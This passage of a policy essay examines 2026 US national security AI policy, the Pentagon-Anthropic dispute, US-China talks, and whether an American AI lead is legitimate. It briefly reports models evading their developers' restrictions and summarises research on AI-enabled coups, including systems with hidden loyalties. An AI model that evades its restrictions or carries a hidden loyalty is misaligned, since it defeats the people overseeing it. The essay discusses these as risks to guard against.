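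The Pentagon had a democratic argument, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers would work under different private policies that could change whenever a company did. Anthropic's position was also reasonable. A company can ordinarily decide what to sell, and "all lawful purposes" gives the buyer great freedom when the buyer's own lawyers interpret the law. The Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and it did turn to other vendors. The supply chain designation went further by punishing Anthropic for its terms.

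In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a commentary by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen wrote that NSPM-11 settles who controls a system once the government is using it, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. That decision could fall to the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought Congress should decide. He wanted it to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the coming rules on autonomous weapons into law. Legislation would answer the objection to unelected executives setting the rules, and a later president could not undo it alone.

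The dispute also works against a policy of dominance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked in the same commentary how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. By September 2026 the dispute had reached federal court. Klare reported that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some capacity, and thought the two sides might still settle.

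### How much changed

Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to its removal of guardrails on AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC wrote that Trump had paid "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. It also objected to the references to the privacy of "American citizens," because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

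Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the policies. Experts from both parties had long argued that humans must remain responsible for military AI, he wrote, and the new memorandum's emphasis on accountability was consistent with Biden's. He considered an update to the autonomous weapons directive sensible and already expected. But he worried about who would carry out the policy. In his view, the White House had shown for eighteen months that it believed executive power had no constraints, and a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

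Oversight did remain similar under both presidents, who left enforcement to the agencies and stated that their memoranda gave nobody a right to sue. But Horowitz's argument does not rebut EPIC's complaint about the missing framework, because NSPM-11 contains general requirements for testing and security but no equivalent of NSM-25's detailed steps for high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) accordingly described a "decisive shift" from governance first to speed first.

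Klare, by contrast, thought the administration had become more cautious since 2025. He pointed to the memorandum's testing requirements and to a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. He attributed the change partly to models that had evaded their developers' restrictions and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. The change was smaller than he suggested, because the 2025 Action Plan had already recommended testing advanced models for national security risks. These precautions also deal mainly with unreliable or dangerous systems, whereas EPIC was concerned with people's rights.

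### The guidance that was due in September

Trump left much of the detail for later, giving officials 90 days, until September 3, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, add a classified annex to the memorandum, and plan for more computing power. The governance policy could restore some of the missing safeguards, because Trump asked that it include reporting requirements and be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies.

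The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated weapons directive by early December 2026, although it could have issued one without announcing it. The status of the governance policy is also unclear, and the annex would be secret in any case. The directive determines which weapons count as autonomous and therefore need extra review, so more weapons would escape review under a narrow definition. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

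The military has acted before the matter is clear. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

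### Talks with China

While pursuing dominance, the administration also began to discuss limits with China, its main rival. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*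 that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

A country can seek both dominance and limits on AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited some nuclear weapons while competing in others. An American lead would do little to stop a faulty Chinese system from starting a war by accident, so Washington has a reason to want Chinese restraint too. But China has less reason to accept limits if it expects the United States to use them to lock in a lead. Each side would also want to check that the other was complying, which is hard with an unwritten promise.

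The agreement Bessent described also resembles one of the limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. By the administration's reasoning, the two cases differ because an elected president, unlike a supplier, may bind the military. But the agreement would bind soldiers only if they received it as an order, and the updated directive on autonomous weapons would be the natural place for that order.

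## Does national advantage make AI power legitimate?

American officials have often relied on an argument that nobody sets out in full in the four documents. It has five steps:

1. Some country will lead the world in AI.
2. If the United States does not lead, China will, and a Chinese lead would spread repression.
3. The United States is a democracy, so an American lead would do less harm to freedom.
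4. An American lead is therefore better than the likely alternative.
5. American AI power is therefore legitimate.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions and a comparison, and evidence could count for or against each. Only step 5 moves from "better than the alternative" to "rightful", and nothing in the earlier steps supports that move. A town might be safer under one armed gang than under a crueler one, but that would not give the milder gang a right to collect taxes.

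If steps 1 to 4 are true, the comparison still gives the United States a good reason to compete and its allies a good reason to help. But those steps do not show that the FBI may use an AI system to read a particular person's messages, or that Washington may decide which chips another country can buy.

### What makes power rightful

The 2021 commission wrote of power that is legitimate in citizens' eyes, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's sense of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Weber thought that people's faith in a social order made it more stable than self-interest or habit could. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the belief that an institution is legitimate from the right to rule, and step 5 concerns the right to rule.

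Whether a government has that right depends partly on what it uses the power for, whether it is the proper body to hold it, whether it follows fair procedures, and whether the people subject to the power can find and correct mistakes. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that new or newly intense forms of power must generally meet standards of procedure and authority. He added a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that these standards are met. He had secret and complex computer systems in mind, so his requirement applies directly to the classified uses of AI that Biden and Trump tried to govern.

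Whether American AI is ahead of China's does not affect whether a particular use of it is legitimate. Suppose an immigration agency uses AI to detect forged documents. The purpose is sound, and the agency has the authority if Congress gave it the job. But the procedure is unfair if officials check only applicants from countries the president dislikes, and nobody can correct an error if rejected applicants cannot learn the reason or appeal.

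Buchanan and Keohane treated comparison with the alternatives as one of several tests of a global institution's legitimacy. They counted it against an institution if a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits, but they also wanted the institution to respect basic human rights, keep to its own rules and be open enough for outsiders to hold it to account.

### People abroad have no vote

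American voters choose the American government, but a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital runs on American AI has no say in that choice. Buchanan and Keohane, writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, say that ruling includes making rules and attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to following them. Their description also fits a government that sets terms for other countries' technology. The 2025 Action Plan proposed financing for foreign buyers who meet American requirements and tariffs on allies who sell adversaries what the United States withholds. An American election cannot authorize the government to rule people who could not take part in it.

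The best reply is that every government affects foreigners and none lets them all vote. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil pay more, and few people would call the increase illegitimate. A foreign government can also turn down an American AI package, which is a good answer as long as it can buy from someone else. But the closer the Trump administration comes to dominance, the less a buyer's agreement shows that it consented freely. And if the buyer is an autocrat, the agreement is weak evidence that the country's people consented.

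Washington could answer part of the objection without giving foreigners a vote. It could let customers inspect the systems they depend on, give them a role in setting standards, and make it practical for them to change suppliers. The coalition that the 2021 commission proposed would have given allies some of this influence, but it would have left out most of the world's people.

### A lead for the country or for a few people in it

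Particular officials and companies, not whole countries, operate AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warned that an American monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could empower dictators inside the United States. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, described the view that whoever first builds such a system will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They observed that even if this is right, it is unclear whether the winning state could remain internally stable.

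Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, explained in 2025 how AI could make a coup easier. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent. A head of state might deploy military systems loyal to him personally, a developer might sell systems with a hidden loyalty, or a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves. The chain of command in Trump's 2026 memorandum would not protect against a coup by the president.

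A defender of the American lead can answer that somebody will face this temptation wherever the best AI is built. In China, the Communist Party already rules without rivals. The United States has independent courts, fifty state governments, a free press and several competing AI companies, all of which make it harder to seize power. The Forethought researchers also proposed safeguards, such as checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. This answer is strong, but it relies on these checks rather than on the lead. If a president or Congress removed them to move faster, that would also remove the reason to trust an American lead more than a Chinese one.

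### Is China racing?

The argument also depends on a rival trying to win. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was between American companies. AGI means AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, and that the government's main aim was to spread existing AI through the economy.

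Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that China's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the country's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

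Some evidence supports the race story. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government could keep a military project out of its published plans. Much of the case against the race story also comes from one circle of researchers. Transformer based most of its report on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues also draw on.

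Other critics accept that the United States and China are competing but doubt that either can win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2025) argued that neither could achieve true technological dominance. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, pointed out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country whose lead lasts only months may have little time to set rules for everyone else.

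A supporter of American leadership can reply by making the argument without AGI. In 2021 the commission was worried about surveillance systems, networks and platforms, and China could dominate the market for those without attempting superintelligence. Spreading AI through the economy is also a form of competition, and it is close to what the White House meant in 2025 by a race.

If this reply is right, step 2 still holds but is less urgent. If China is mainly trying to sell useful products, spending a few extra months testing an American model is unlikely to make anyone lose their freedom. The US government has not always acted as if every month mattered, either. Rendall and colleagues noted that it had allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also feared that talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

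### When regulation becomes a question of survival

Abiri focused more on how people use the idea of an AI race than on whether the race is real. He argued that talk of national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival." A legislator might ordinarily weigh a safety test's benefits against its drawbacks, but any drawback looks too great once the question is whether America will lose to China. Abiri called the result the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now in exchange for a lasting lead. He thought this sacrifice would not achieve its own aims because the lead would not last, good rules often help companies, and unregulated AI would create new dangers for national security.

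Politicians and companies do appeal to national advantage when they argue against AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," not to burden developers with European-style rules. Lawfare quoted the leader of a technology trade group calling a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China."

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the habit more systematically. She analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes. Three ideas came up often among industry witnesses, and senators took them up:

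- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building technology that advances the nation's values and interests, which Leach calls "AI nationalism."

An executive at the chip company Nvidia wanted the Senate to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead." Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. Leach concluded that this kind of talk closed off opportunities for criticism.

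Her study is good evidence of what people said, but weaker evidence of how common each idea was, because she gives representative examples rather than counts and two different totals for the witnesses (21 and 16). It also cannot show that the rhetoric changed any law.

Appeals to competition with China have had mixed success against AI regulation in legislatures. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he signed a milder safety law a year later. The ten-year ban on state regulation passed the House of Representatives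 in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Biden's memorandum, by contrast, used the competition with China to justify a policy that included new safeguards.

Describing AI development as a race is a powerful argument against regulation, but it does not always succeed. Defenders of this language can rightly say that some threats are urgent and that a government would be irresponsible to discuss them as if they were not. But they then have a duty to show how a particular rule would reduce the country's lead, and by how much.

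### The strongest case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for keeping democracies ahead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy." In Transformer's summary, a group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to advanced chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their superiority in AI "into a durable advantage."

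Amodei's company sells AI and would gain from a faster American build-out, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument. Its best version is that democracies can correct their governments' abuses. All governments sometimes abuse power, but voters can remove an elected government, judges can stop it, and journalists can publish what it did. In the 1970s, after reporters and Senate investigators exposed FBI and CIA spying on Americans, Congress created a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber and a special court to approve surveillance. People under a one-party state have no comparable way to force a change. If AI is about to make governments much stronger, it matters a great deal that people can still correct the strongest one.

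By the same argument, unilateral restraint could be a mistake. If the United States stopped developing military AI and China continued, the world would have just as much dangerous technology, and more of it would belong to a government its people cannot remove. A democracy that cares about rights therefore has a reason to stay strong enough to protect them.

This is a much better argument than the five steps at the start of the section, but it supports a different conclusion. An elected government deserves more trust because people can correct it, so it deserves less when it makes correction harder. Secrecy does this, which is why Lazar's publicity requirement matters here. The reforms of the 1970s came only after years of secret abuse. With AI, a government could watch many more people over a similar period, including the journalists and opposition politicians who might otherwise have exposed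 the abuse.

Amodei accepts much of this. In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon followed similar reasoning. This restraint need not give China the lead, because a country can refuse to spy on its own citizens and still build the best models.

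Amodei's plan for other countries is harder to reconcile with legitimacy. People who become citizens of a democracy under threat from a superior foreign military have not freely chosen democracy, even if they are better off afterward. A durable advantage would also last through many elections, including ones won by leaders Amodei would not trust with it.

### China's claim to speak for the world

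China makes its own case that its role in AI is legitimate. Premier Li Qiang announced a global action plan for AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the White House published its own plan. The Wire China reported that he called for "global solidarity" to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. He also called for global technical standards. China wanted the United Nations to play a central role, promised to help developing countries, and proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation.

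The two governments thus appealed to different sources of legitimacy. The White House spoke of American values and an alliance of countries using American technology, while China promised to include every state in decisions about AI. China's offer responds to the complaint that people abroad have no say in American decisions. It may attract governments that expect to keep buying other countries' AI for decades.

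But China's plan offers influence to governments, many of which do not answer to their people. A ruler who joined a UN body on AI could still use facial recognition against the opposition at home. China also censors political topics in many of the open models it promotes. It does poorly on the tests of publicity and correction, regardless of its standing among other states.

The American plan may have made China's look more generous than it was. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when both plans came out. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

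### If the leading democracy weakens its own checks

A thought experiment helps show how much the argument depends on democracy. Suppose the United States gains a large and lasting lead in AI, and its president then begins to ignore court orders, uses AI to find and investigate critics, and changes election rules so that the opposition can hardly win. American models remain the best in the world, and China remains more repressive than the United States.

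Step 4 might still hold, because a damaged democracy can be better than a dictatorship. Step 5 would fail, because the president would hold power that voters could no longer take back and judges could no longer limit. The only remaining argument that American AI power was legitimate would be American strength, and China could make the same argument if it moved ahead. A lead in AI might last for decades, while a government can weaken its courts within a single term.

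Several organizations try to measure how healthy American democracy is. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg institute that combines the judgments of thousands of experts, downgraded the United States from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" in its 2026 report. It attributed the decline mainly to weaker checks on the president and found much less change in elections. Freedom House, a research and advocacy group, still rated the country "Free" in 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a "flawed democracy" since its 2016 index, well before Trump's second term. Bright Line Watch, which surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 the following February.

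These ratings depend heavily on expert opinion, and researchers dispute how far to trust it. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage, because a leader can weaken courts and the press for years before election results show it. Political scientists in the United States also lean left, so a critic may reasonably suspect that they judge a Republican president more harshly.

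V-Dem's separate measurements matter more than the dispute over scores, because a country can hold competitive elections while its courts and legislature lose control over the president. Between elections, which come every two or four years, only judges and members of Congress can stop an unlawful use of AI, and only if the president obeys them.
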